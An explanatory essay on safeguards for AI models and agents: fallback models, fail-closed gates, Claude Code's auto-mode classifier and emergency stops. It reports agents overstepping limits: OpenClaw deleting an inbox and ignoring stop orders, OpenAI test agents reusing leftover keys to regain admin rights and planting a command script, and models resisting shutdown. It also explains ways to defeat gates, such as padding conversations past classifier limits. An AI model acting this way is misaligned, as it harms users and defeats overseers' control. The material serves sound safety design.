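| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No restriction | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that could lead to serious harm. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Nobody has verified an Opus model the way engineers verify the simple controller in a Simplex design. An Opus model is a safer fallback for biology questions only because it is less capable, and a future fallback model may be capable enough to need a fallback itself.

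Most requests that a classifier flags as dangerous are probably harmless, as calculated earlier, and a fallback gives most of those users a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. The harmful requests also reach the weaker model, whose own safeguards may miss some. Using a fallback is still reasonable if the weaker model adds little to what an attacker could already get. The evidence supports this for security tasks, where Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its fallback performed about as well as Opus 4.8, which was already on the market.

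Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either rephrase the request or send it to a weaker model.

Companies that build products on Claude through its programming interface (API) have no fallback model unless they set one up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a blocked request returns a normal response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, not an error. The response may contain no text, so software that checks only for errors could show its users a blank reply. Developers can have the API retry the request on the model Anthropic recommends, or name up to three models to try in order.

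Even then, if the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a product that worked in testing may start refusing requests when usage is high. Only a classifier's decision triggers the switch to Opus, so if Fable itself is overloaded, the API returns an error without trying Opus.

OpenAI set up similar routing for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking, and the company was still refining its notices to users. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the switch appeared in a notice and in the model name recorded in the logs. If an account was flagged repeatedly, OpenAI could also reroute all of its traffic until the user resolved the flags through the Trusted Access programme or the restriction expired.

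Account-wide routing is a much harsher response than a fallback for one conversation. A security engineer who sets off several false positives could have all their other work sent to the older model too, and Vaughan points to dozens of reports of false positives. OpenAI does not always use a fallback. Its example of how GPT-5.5 handles a risky security request by default shows a message that the chat was flagged, with a suggestion to rephrase.

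### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one restriction, unlike the rest, weakened the model's answers without telling the user. It applied when the system detected a request for help developing advanced AI models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the methods that Anthropic listed in the original system card, its safety report on the model. They included changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, and attaching a small set of extra trained weights.

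Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger within those organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share was probably lower.

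Anthropic imposed the restriction because it was concerned that Fable might speed up other developers who would build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the least likely to obey them. Anthropic hid the restriction so that it could make the restriction narrower, as described earlier.

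Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several objections that came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the secret withdrawal of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

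Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the release. It replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The critics were right to object to the concealment, because a weakened answer that looks normal can do more damage than one openly labelled as coming from a weaker model. An engineer who knows that Opus wrote some code can check it more carefully or try another tool, but one who believes it is Fable's best work may spend days looking for the mistake elsewhere. Users well beyond the 0.03% are also affected, since anyone who gets a disappointing answer can wonder whether the system weakened it on purpose. Disclosing the policy in a 319-page document did not help, because users still could not tell which answers the policy had affected.

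Getting such a mechanism to work properly is also hard. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which Anthropic investigated partly because they looked like distress. The released version did not increase signs of apparent distress.

Howard's complaint was about who gets to use the best models for AI research, and making the switch visible did not address it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely. Anthropic has kept a narrow version of the restriction, and flagged requests now go to Opus 5.

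### One name and two models on a benchmark

When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a test question, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, so testers had to decide how to count Opus's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes two sets of scores from the testing firm Vals AI, one that included Opus's answers and one that counted every block as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus had supplied about 38 percentage points. Without them, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

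The higher GPQA score describes what a student using Anthropic's app could expect, and the lower one describes what a company would get through the API if it never set up a fallback. Neither measures the underlying model's knowledge of science, which outsiders could not test because Anthropic had not publicly released the unrestricted version.

Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, allow a more direct comparison. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable fell back to Opus for the rest of the task in only 20.9% of trials, but it lost more than two-thirds of Mythos's lead over Opus. Tasks on which Mythos was far better than Opus may have triggered most of the fallbacks, or changing models partway through a task may itself hurt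 performance. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the test has only 89 tasks.

How often a fallback occurs depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) saw fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, while Anthropic reported them in under 5% of sessions in ordinary use. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of the output. The 8% is a share of tasks and the 4% a share of output, so they do not show that fallbacks halved. Anthropic reported no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench because its classifiers block the test's basic task, rebuilding a program from its compiled form.

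Testers could also miss the switch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded fallbacks in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those it shared with Opus or handed to it. The tasks differed, so the five-point gap does not isolate the effect of the fallback.

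Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, now records which model produced each answer. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, just as a real failure does. This is a serious problem for anyone testing whether a model is dangerous, because a zero on a hacking test could mean either that the model cannot hack or that a classifier stopped it from trying.

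### Taking powers away from an agent

Switching to a weaker model is often the wrong way to make an agent safer, since a weak model with access to the bank can still empty the account. It usually helps more to keep the model and reduce what it can do. The assistant that pays invoices could drop to any of these modes:

| Reduced mode | What the assistant can still do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
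| Lower spending limit | Pay suppliers up to €500 at a time | It makes many small payments to a thief |
| Payment tool withdrawn | Draft payments for a person to release | A tired employee releases a bad draft |
| Read-only | Look up invoices and answer questions | It reveals confidential records in an answer |

Each mode needs careful limits. An assistant limited to €500 per payment can still lose €20,000 in 40 payments, so the day's total needs a limit too. Read-only access prevents changes to the accounts but doesn't keep their contents secret, especially if the assistant can still send email. Removing the payment tool works only if no other tool can make payments, and an assistant that can still run commands on a computer may find another way to make them.

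The controlling program has to enforce the restriction by replacing the agent's credentials or refusing its tool calls, rather than by instructing the model. The restriction also has to cover any other agents to which the agent has already given work. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that an agent should never be able to give others more authority than it has. Under that rule, if the main assistant becomes read-only, its helpers should also lose their access to the bank.

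If the assistant loses its powers after marking an invoice as paid but before sending the money, the accounts will show a payment that the supplier never received. The controlling program should finish or undo a step that is already under way, unless that step is the dangerous one. A person has to decide when to restore the powers, because the assistant shouldn't be able to restore its own, and a timer would restore them whether or not anyone had found the cause of the problem.

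Most designs for such modes are still proposals. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a hospital assistant that can read health records but not alter them, and whose access keys reach only a few medical databases and data without patients' names. Changes to a patient's treatment go to a clinician. Sharma and Shah propose that a system continue with a warning, retry, use a fallback, ask a person or stop, depending on its confidence. They state that their numerical examples are not test results.

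*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on testing and validating agents. It found that 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave on tasks, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent remains reliable over time as its memory, software and surroundings change. The paper counted studies without judging their quality, and it lists limits on autonomy and monitoring during use among the subjects that need more work. Testing an agent only with its full powers would leave its reduced mode untested, along with the switch into that mode and the return to normal.

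### When the fallback has the same fault

A backup gives little protection if the same fault affects both it and the main system. If a car's main and backup controllers both rely on a speedometer that reads too low, both will brake too late. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary duplication is still vulnerable to shared faults and design mistakes, which are common in systems that learn from data. It recommends backups that use different methods or different sensors.

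A fallback model can fail for the same reason as the main one, because the system re-runs the same request with the same documents attached. If instructions that a criminal hid in an invoice have manipulated Fable, they may also manipulate Opus, the fallback. Switching models makes sense when the first model is dangerous because it is too capable, but if the danger is in the document, removing the document or withdrawing the payment tool would help more.

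People can also mistake a reduced mode for normal service even when nobody is hiding it. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's API can send later messages in the conversation directly to the fallback model. Each response still names the model that wrote it, but these responses have no marker of a switch because no model has declined a request. A program that counts only the markers could therefore record one fallback in a conversation where Opus wrote ten answers. Similarly, a person who overlooks the notice in the app could judge Fable by answers that came from Opus.

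With agents, this kind of confusion can cause losses. Suppose the invoice assistant has been restricted to drafting payments, but the finance department thinks it is still sending them. That month's wages will be late because the drafts are still waiting for approval on payday. Logging the change isn't enough, since it won't alert staff who don't read the log. The system should alert whoever has to release the payments, and the accounts software should mark each one "draft, not sent" where staff will look when an employee asks about the money.

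## Fail-closed behaviour when a safeguard breaks

The account-number check in the invoice example is software, so it can crash, time out or return something the controlling program cannot read. The program must then either hold the payment (fail closed) or send it (fail open).

### One payment through a broken gate

A gate is a check that an action must pass before the controlling program carries it out. Here the assistant outputs an instruction to pay €4,800 to the new account. The controlling program holds the instruction, sends the details to the gate and starts a two-second timer. A working gate would return "allow" or "block", but no reply arrives. The program cannot distinguish between a crashed gate, a slow gate and a reply lost when the connection dropped.

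When a gate breaks, the system should first try it again, since many faults last only a moment. This is safe because a check changes nothing. Retrying an action can duplicate its effects, such as paying a supplier twice. Because of this risk, Anthropic does not let its coding agent, Claude Code, re-send a request that breaks off after the model has completed a tool call.

If the second attempt also fails, a fail-open program pays, and the accounts show an ordinary payment. A fail-closed program withholds the payment, labels it "not checked" instead of "suspicious", and alerts the finance department.

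Programmers can make a system fail open by accident. A gate has three possible outcomes, yes, no and unknown, so a program that records only yes or no has to record "unknown" as one of them. If a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library cannot run, for instance because a developer entered an invalid model name, the library by default reports that the check found nothing wrong. The check could be off for months, until someone corrects the name. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter alternative "Fail-Secure Mode", which matches locksmiths' usage but could easily mislead a developer who takes "safe" literally.

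### When closing is worth the cost

Let q be the share of requests that are harmful, H the harm done by each one that gets through, and V the value lost when the gate blocks a harmless one. During an outage, failing open costs q × H per request on average, and failing closed costs (1 − q) × V. Failing closed is cheaper when:

q × H > (1 − q) × V

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and each blocked harmless request loses 10 cents. Failing closed for 10,000 requests then loses 9,999 × $0.10, or about $1,000, and stops one harmful request. It therefore saves money if a harmful request would cost more than about $1,000.

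The rule omits the length of the outage because a longer outage multiplies both sides equally. In practice V may grow as the outage continues, because a customer who loses almost nothing by waiting a minute may go elsewhere after a day.

A service that fails open runs without its check during an outage, so it should fail closed if it would do more harm than good unchecked. In this example, if a working check catches nine in ten harmful requests, the service is worth running with the check until a harmful case costs about $10,000, ignoring false alarms. If a harmful case costs between $1,000 and $10,000, the service is worth running only while the check works. Above $10,000, the company should not offer the service even with a working check.

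H is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one harmful request in 1,000 causes $10 million of damage and the other 999 cause none, the average is $10,000. A company that looked only at the harmful requests it had seen so far would probably estimate that H is near zero and leave the gate open.

### Attackers who break the gate on purpose

The $1,000 figure assumes that the gate fails at random. An attacker who can make it fail will send harmful requests while it is down, which raises q. Some requests can themselves cause the check to fail. In Claude Code, for example, a conversation can grow too long for the classifier to read, and an attacker might cause this by filling a document with padding.

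| Share of unchecked requests that are harmful | Harm per case above which closing pays, at 10 cents per blocked harmless request |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $9.90 |
| 1 in 2 | $0.10 |

A gate that outsiders can break should therefore nearly always fail closed. The first row is more like a service with a second safeguard. If the model refuses nine in ten harmful requests, only one request in 100,000 is both harmful and likely to succeed, which makes the case for closing ten times weaker.

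When a service stops if its safeguard breaks, an attacker can stop the service by breaking the safeguard. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe a fail-closed gate for robots controlled by a language model. They acknowledge that their security model does not prevent attacks that make the gate unavailable. A company that uses a fail-closed gate also needs defences against these attacks, such as limits on how many requests one account can send.

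### Three checks and 26 hours

Each fail-closed check adds its own outages to those of the service. If a request has to pass three checks, and each is up 99.9% of the time, all three are up 0.999³, or about 99.7%, of the time. Together they would block every request for about 26 hours a year, compared with just under nine hours for a single check.

For a service with a million requests a day, 26 hours of blocking would turn away about 1.1 million harmless requests and stop about 110 harmful ones. At 10 cents each, the harmless requests are worth about $110,000, or $1,000 for every harmful request stopped.

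The 26-hour total is for checks that fail independently. If they all run in one data centre and always go down together, the total could be as low as nine hours. A company can also pay for a second copy of each check. If the two copies failed independently and either could do the job, the blocking would fall to about a minute and a half a year. Real copies share bugs and faulty updates, so the reduction would be smaller.

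Failing open is less risky when several checks look for the same danger. Three independent checks would all be down at once for about 0.03 seconds a year. But if one check looks for wrong account numbers, another for duplicate invoices and a third for hidden instructions, every outage means that nothing is checking for at least one of those dangers.

### What cloud filters do by default

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filter on Azure OpenAI, a service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The response still carries the normal success code, but it includes an error entry that reads "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry, which lets them make their product fail closed by discarding the answer. Developers who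 don't check may never learn that the filter was down. Microsoft requires customers to get approval before turning these filters off completely, but an outage can leave requests unfiltered without that approval.

Microsoft's tool for building agents, Copilot Studio, has a similar default for actions. A company can connect an outside security service that reviews each tool call before it runs. According to Microsoft's prerelease documentation, if the service doesn't return a decision within one second, the tool runs anyway, although administrators can choose to block the call on errors and timeouts instead.

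A one-second limit can let actions through even when nothing has broken. If 1% of reviews take longer than a second, 1% of tool calls run without a review. The slow reviews are probably the ones with the most text, so an attacker who can lengthen the conversation may be able to avoid review.

The same filter can fail open in one product and closed in another. Model Armor is a Google Cloud screening service that customers can attach to models on the Vertex platform. Promptfoo's guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* reports that, according to Google's documentation, Vertex may skip the screening and continue when Model Armor is unavailable. By contrast, LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to models from many companies, rejects the request by default if Model Armor returns an error.

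Promptfoo warns that a normal answer from Vertex does not prove that the screening ran. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that customers have to turn on logging to see the screening results. Users are unlikely to report that the screening didn't run, because they still get their answers.

Failing open is often defensible for a chatbot that only writes text. The typical harmful output may be an offensive paragraph that does far less than $1,000 of damage, and the model refuses many dangerous requests even without the filter. Failing open is harder to defend for tool calls, because an agent can delete a database or send a payment before anyone looks at the log.

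Providers also have a commercial reason to fail open. Paying customers complain within minutes of an outage, while a person harmed by an unfiltered request may not be a customer. Under the cost rule, a company should count everyone's losses, but it will be tempted to count mainly its own.

### How Claude Code handles a broken check

Anthropic chose to fail closed in auto mode, the automatic check that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. A classifier reviews risky actions before they run, and Anthropic documents what happens when it cannot give a usable verdict:

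| Fault | What happens to the action | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier is overloaded, times out or cannot be reached | It does not run | The model sees the error and usually tries again |
| The classifier returns an unreadable answer | It does not run | A retry usually works |
| A separate safety filter blocks the classifier's request because of earlier conversation content | It does not run | The model moves on to other tasks, since a retry would fail too |
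| The conversation is too long to check, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | It does not run unless the user approves it | A user who is present gets an ordinary approval prompt |
| Another program changes the action after the check | It does not run | The model can submit the action for a new check |

The fault in the last row can occur without an outage. If the gate approves a payment and another program then changes the account number, the approval no longer covers the payment that would go out.

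Auto mode also distinguishes actions it judged dangerous from actions it could not check. In one of its messages for the second case, Anthropic writes that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety". The model should look for a safer method after a real denial, but it can wait and retry after a timeout. Meanwhile, it can still read and search files, because those actions never go to the classifier.

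A fail-closed gate can turn a minor fault into a complete stoppage. In earlier versions of Claude Code, an expired login made every request to the classifier fail, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until someone renewed the login. Claude Code now renews the login itself and retries once. Anthropic's gateway software similarly blocks a request if it cannot read its record of what a company has spent.

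Claude Code's auto mode responds differently to repeated denials and repeated faults. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Several denials may mean that the agent keeps trying to do something the user would not want. A missing verdict is not evidence against the agent, so where the check runs on Anthropic's servers, auto mode stops only after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

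A single denial does not end the session, because even a low false-positive rate makes a mistaken denial likely over many calls. Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. If the errors are independent, a session with 250 such calls has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken denial. After a denial, the agent can usually find another way to do the work.

### When the check runs and gets it wrong

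Failing closed does not help when a check runs normally but returns the wrong verdict. Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reduces that to 0.4% but also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. On 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the two stages together missed 17%. The 17% represents about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the full system missed 5.7%.

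Later tests were more favourable. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the files and settings it was protecting. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, which makes it less likely that the company had only patched the classifier against examples it knew about.

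An outside stress test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). This was partly because it lets some kinds of action through without consulting the classifier, but it still missed 70% of the actions that should have gone to the classifier.

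The two sets of results need not conflict. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they probably contain more obvious overreach than the stress test. To find out how often auto mode would fail on its own work, a company has to test it on that work.

### Default-deny and watchdog timers

Under default-deny permissions, the system blocks every action that nobody has explicitly allowed. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, and it makes failing closed much easier to build. If the payment program needs a fresh approval from the gate before it can use the bank password, a crashed gate issues no approvals, so no money moves. If the program instead relies on a list of forbidden accounts and the list fails to load, it treats every account as allowed.

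Default-deny blocks an action when the check works but no rule permits the action, while failing closed blocks it when the check cannot finish. A system can have the first without the second, for example if it keeps a strict list of approved suppliers but skips the check whenever the database is slow.

Auto mode applies default-deny to authorisation, so its classifier treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. However, it lets agents edit files inside the project without a check, since developers can review and undo those changes.

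Default-deny does not alert anyone when the gate stops working. Engineers use a watchdog timer to detect this kind of failure. The timer counts down, and the program it monitors has to reset it at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer reaches zero and triggers a response the engineers chose in advance, such as restarting the program or closing the payment route. The timer has to run separately from the program, or the same crash could stop both.

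A watchdog is reliable only if the signal that resets it shows whether the system is working. Claude Code has a watchdog that cuts off a model's response when data stops arriving. On some connections, earlier versions counted only complete pieces of the response and ignored the server's keep-alive signals, so the watchdog sometimes cut off responses while the connection was still working. For a gate, missing a real failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. A payment gate that has lost its rules can keep resetting the timer while it approves everything. A better test is to send the gate a fake payment every few minutes and raise an alarm if the gate doesn't block it.

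### Keeping a few emergency actions available

Blocking every action can leave a machine unable to protect anyone, so Chepuri and Srivastava split a robot's actions into two groups. Ordinary actions, such as carrying a package to a room, fail closed. The gate rejects such an action if the robot's authorisation has expired, a required field is missing, information about the robot's position is out of date, or the checking program itself reports an error. The gate also gives a reason and may request clarification.

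A few emergency actions can stay available under a separate policy that people approve in advance. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest stopping, removing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for human help. Each action is allowed only in narrowly defined conditions, because a robot that lets go could free a trapped hand but could also drop a heavy load on someone's head.

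Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against the common shortcut of letting the robot carry out the model's raw instruction when the gate has crashed. They recommend making the gate a mandatory part of the route to the motors and configuring the watchdog accordingly. This is sound advice, but they have not yet tested the design in a full simulator or with standard robot software, so nobody has shown how well the emergency group works when the gate is down.

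The emergency policy must not depend on whatever has just failed. If the robot looks up its safe position on the same server that runs the gate, a crash makes both unavailable. The invoice assistant's emergency action might be to message the finance department, but the message won't arrive if it has to pass through the broken gate.

### When blocking can also kill

In a hospital, blocking an action can lead to a patient's death. Suppose a system checks every drug order for allergies and dangerous doses before a medicine cabinet unlocks, and its server goes down for an hour. The invented figures below show how the cost rule works when blocking orders and letting them through can both cause deaths. One order in 1,000 contains an error, and each error has a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient.

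| Type of order | Chance that an hour's delay kills the patient | Deaths per 1,000 orders if the cabinet opens | Deaths per 1,000 orders if it stays locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | 1 in 500 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Routine | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Failing closed would cause 20 times as many deaths as failing open among the emergency patients, while failing open would cause 100 times as many as failing closed among the routine ones. A single setting for the whole hospital would therefore be badly wrong for one group. The cabinet should release adrenaline for a patient in shock but keep next week's tablets locked until the check is working again.

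The robot's emergency actions mostly reduce what the machine is doing, but the hospital's have to include giving powerful drugs. A cabinet that opens whenever the server fails would help people steal opioids, so morphine may need a second member of staff to confirm the order.

Hospitals can also give clinicians an override, often called "breaking the glass". The clinician opens the cabinet, the system records who did it and why, and a colleague reviews the record later. The override relies on the clinician's knowledge of how urgent the case is, which the broken server cannot determine. This works as long as overrides are rare. If nurses have to use the override 20 times a shift, they will do it as inattentively as users click through approval prompts.

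### Gates that staff switch off

A fail-closed gate protects people only while it is switched on. If a broken gate holds up wages on payday, the finance department will look for a way around it. If staff turn the gate off and forget to turn it back on for a month, payments go unchecked for about 730 hours, compared with 26 hours a year if the three checks had failed open. Failing closed reduces the unchecked time only if staff leave the gate off for less than 26 hours a year in total.

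Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of the active command-line users had written standing permissions, many of them broad enough to let the agent run any code, though auto mode suspends the broadest ones while it is on. Most of these users were presumably reacting to constant prompts rather than outages, so the figures do not measure how people would respond to a safeguard that breaks once a month.

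Even a working gate can lead users to turn it off. Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who needs to take one of these actions has to run the command personally or switch to another mode. Running the command personally leaves the gate in place for everything else, while switching modes removes it from every later action until the user switches back.

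An override should therefore release one held payment and leave the gate on for the rest. It should record who used it and expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to turn the gate back on. If the finance department still needs an override every week, the company should make the gate more reliable, or use the cost rule to decide whether some payments are small enough to go out unchecked.

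## Emergency stops for AI agents

A gate can hold the next payment, but if the invoice assistant has been sending money to a thief all morning, someone has to stop the assistant itself. Factory engineers have detailed rules for emergency stops on machines, but developers are still working out how to stop agents.

### The red button on a machine

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard usually called ISO 13850, covers emergency stops on most machines other than hand-held ones. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must override everything else the machine is doing without disabling other protection, such as fire suppression. The stop stays in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard exempts machines that an emergency stop would not make safer.

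The person pressing an emergency stop should not have to think about the consequences. The designer has to work out beforehand how fast the machine can slow down and in what order its parts should stop. A clerk who sees an AI invoice assistant paying a thief has a reason to hesitate if stopping it also delays that afternoon's wages. The designer could have removed that reason by giving wages a separate route to the bank.

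Another standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains for robot arms. They have rough equivalents for agents:

| Category | What a machine does | Rough equivalent for an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Loses power at once | The controlling program ends immediately, even in the middle of an action |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program finishes or undoes the current step, then ends and loses its credentials |
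| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop but keeps its power | The program pauses but keeps its credentials |

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, engineers may not use a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, when there is danger. A paused agent that still holds a bank password is much like a robot arm stopped with its motors live. A category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, is probably the best model for most agents, unless the step in progress is the dangerous one.

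ISO also forbids designers from using an emergency stop in place of other safeguards, and one good reason is that a stop button works only if somebody presses it.

### A working button that nobody pressed

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called emergency services roughly 18 minutes later. Perez writes that two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. Nobody used the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

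Pressing the button required no permission or expertise and would ordinarily have made riders safer. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that the transit authority later reminded the public that anyone can press it. Some passers-by were evidently willing to help, so they may not have noticed the button or thought to use it.

The authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead of the rider stopped it, and that the rider escaped with a hand injury. One rescue can't show that the campaign worked, but the campaign was inexpensive to try.

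Publicizing a stop button also makes misuse more likely. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. A company similarly has to decide how prominent to make the stop button for its agents. For the invoice assistant, a conspicuous button is probably better, because stopping the assistant by mistake delays some payments, while failing to stop it when necessary can lose the money.

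### Typing "stop" to an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, was using an agent called OpenClaw, running on a Mac mini computer, to tidy her email. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting the inbox. She twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it continued.

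Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, according to her post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Her typed orders reached the model as more text to take into account with the rest of the conversation. Killing the processes ended the controlling program, which had been turning the model's output into deletions. Perez points out that closing an account or cutting a connection will also stop such a program, whatever the model writes next.

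Some models have resisted being shut down in laboratory tests, which show that this can happen but not how common it is. A stop in the controlling program works whether the model is resisting or has lost track of an instruction, so the person stopping it does not need to know which.

Yue's emergency stop worked, but it was in another room. If people can give an agent work from a phone, they should also be able to halt it from the phone. The stop command should reach the controlling program without passing through the model.

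An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. As with Yue's agent, which disregarded its real owner, the outcome depended on how the model interpreted a message. A controlling program can check a password or a security key instead.

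How strict that check should be depends on what the command does. A company could let any employee pause the invoice assistant, much as any rider can stop an escalator, because a pause destroys nothing. Deleting an agent's files or transferring its privileges does much more than stop it, so those commands should require proof of identity.

### What it takes to halt an agent

Suppose the finance department decides to stop the invoice assistant. The first step is to halt the controlling program, so that it no longer turns the model's output into actions. This is harder when the agent runs in several places at once. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down by unplugging one machine.

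The designer also has to decide how much one button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The span should include a second copy of the assistant, which would otherwise keep paying the thief, but not the customer-service agents.

Next, someone has to revoke the assistant's credentials, meaning the passwords and digital keys that let it use the bank and the accounts. This protects the money if the first step missed a copy of the assistant, or if the assistant passed a key to another program. On 19 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test run found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared software store, and used it to make themselves administrators again. The key material would have been useless if OpenAI had already replaced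 the key.

The assistant may also have set up work that continues without it. If it scheduled Friday's payments at the bank, the bank will send them even if the assistant is stopped. It may also have given some invoices to helper agents that run under separate programs. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents installed a script on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Halting the agents would not have removed the script, so whoever stops an agent needs a list of everything it has started.

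An emergency stop can leave actions half-finished. For example, an AI assistant may halt after sending a payment but before recording it, so staff have to compare its records with the bank's before they run the task again.

A halt can also remove something that was preventing harm. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. As Perez recounts, firefighters shut the locomotive down as railway instructions directed, but its engine had been maintaining the pressure in the air brakes. The engineer had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, if an agent were renewing a temporary freeze on a suspicious account every hour, halting the agent would let the freeze expire.

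Operators should start preserving evidence as soon as the agent halts, since rebuilding a machine can erase the record of what happened on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, when the work would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run on their own machines. This experience supports security professionals' complaint that refusals hurt defenders, and Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

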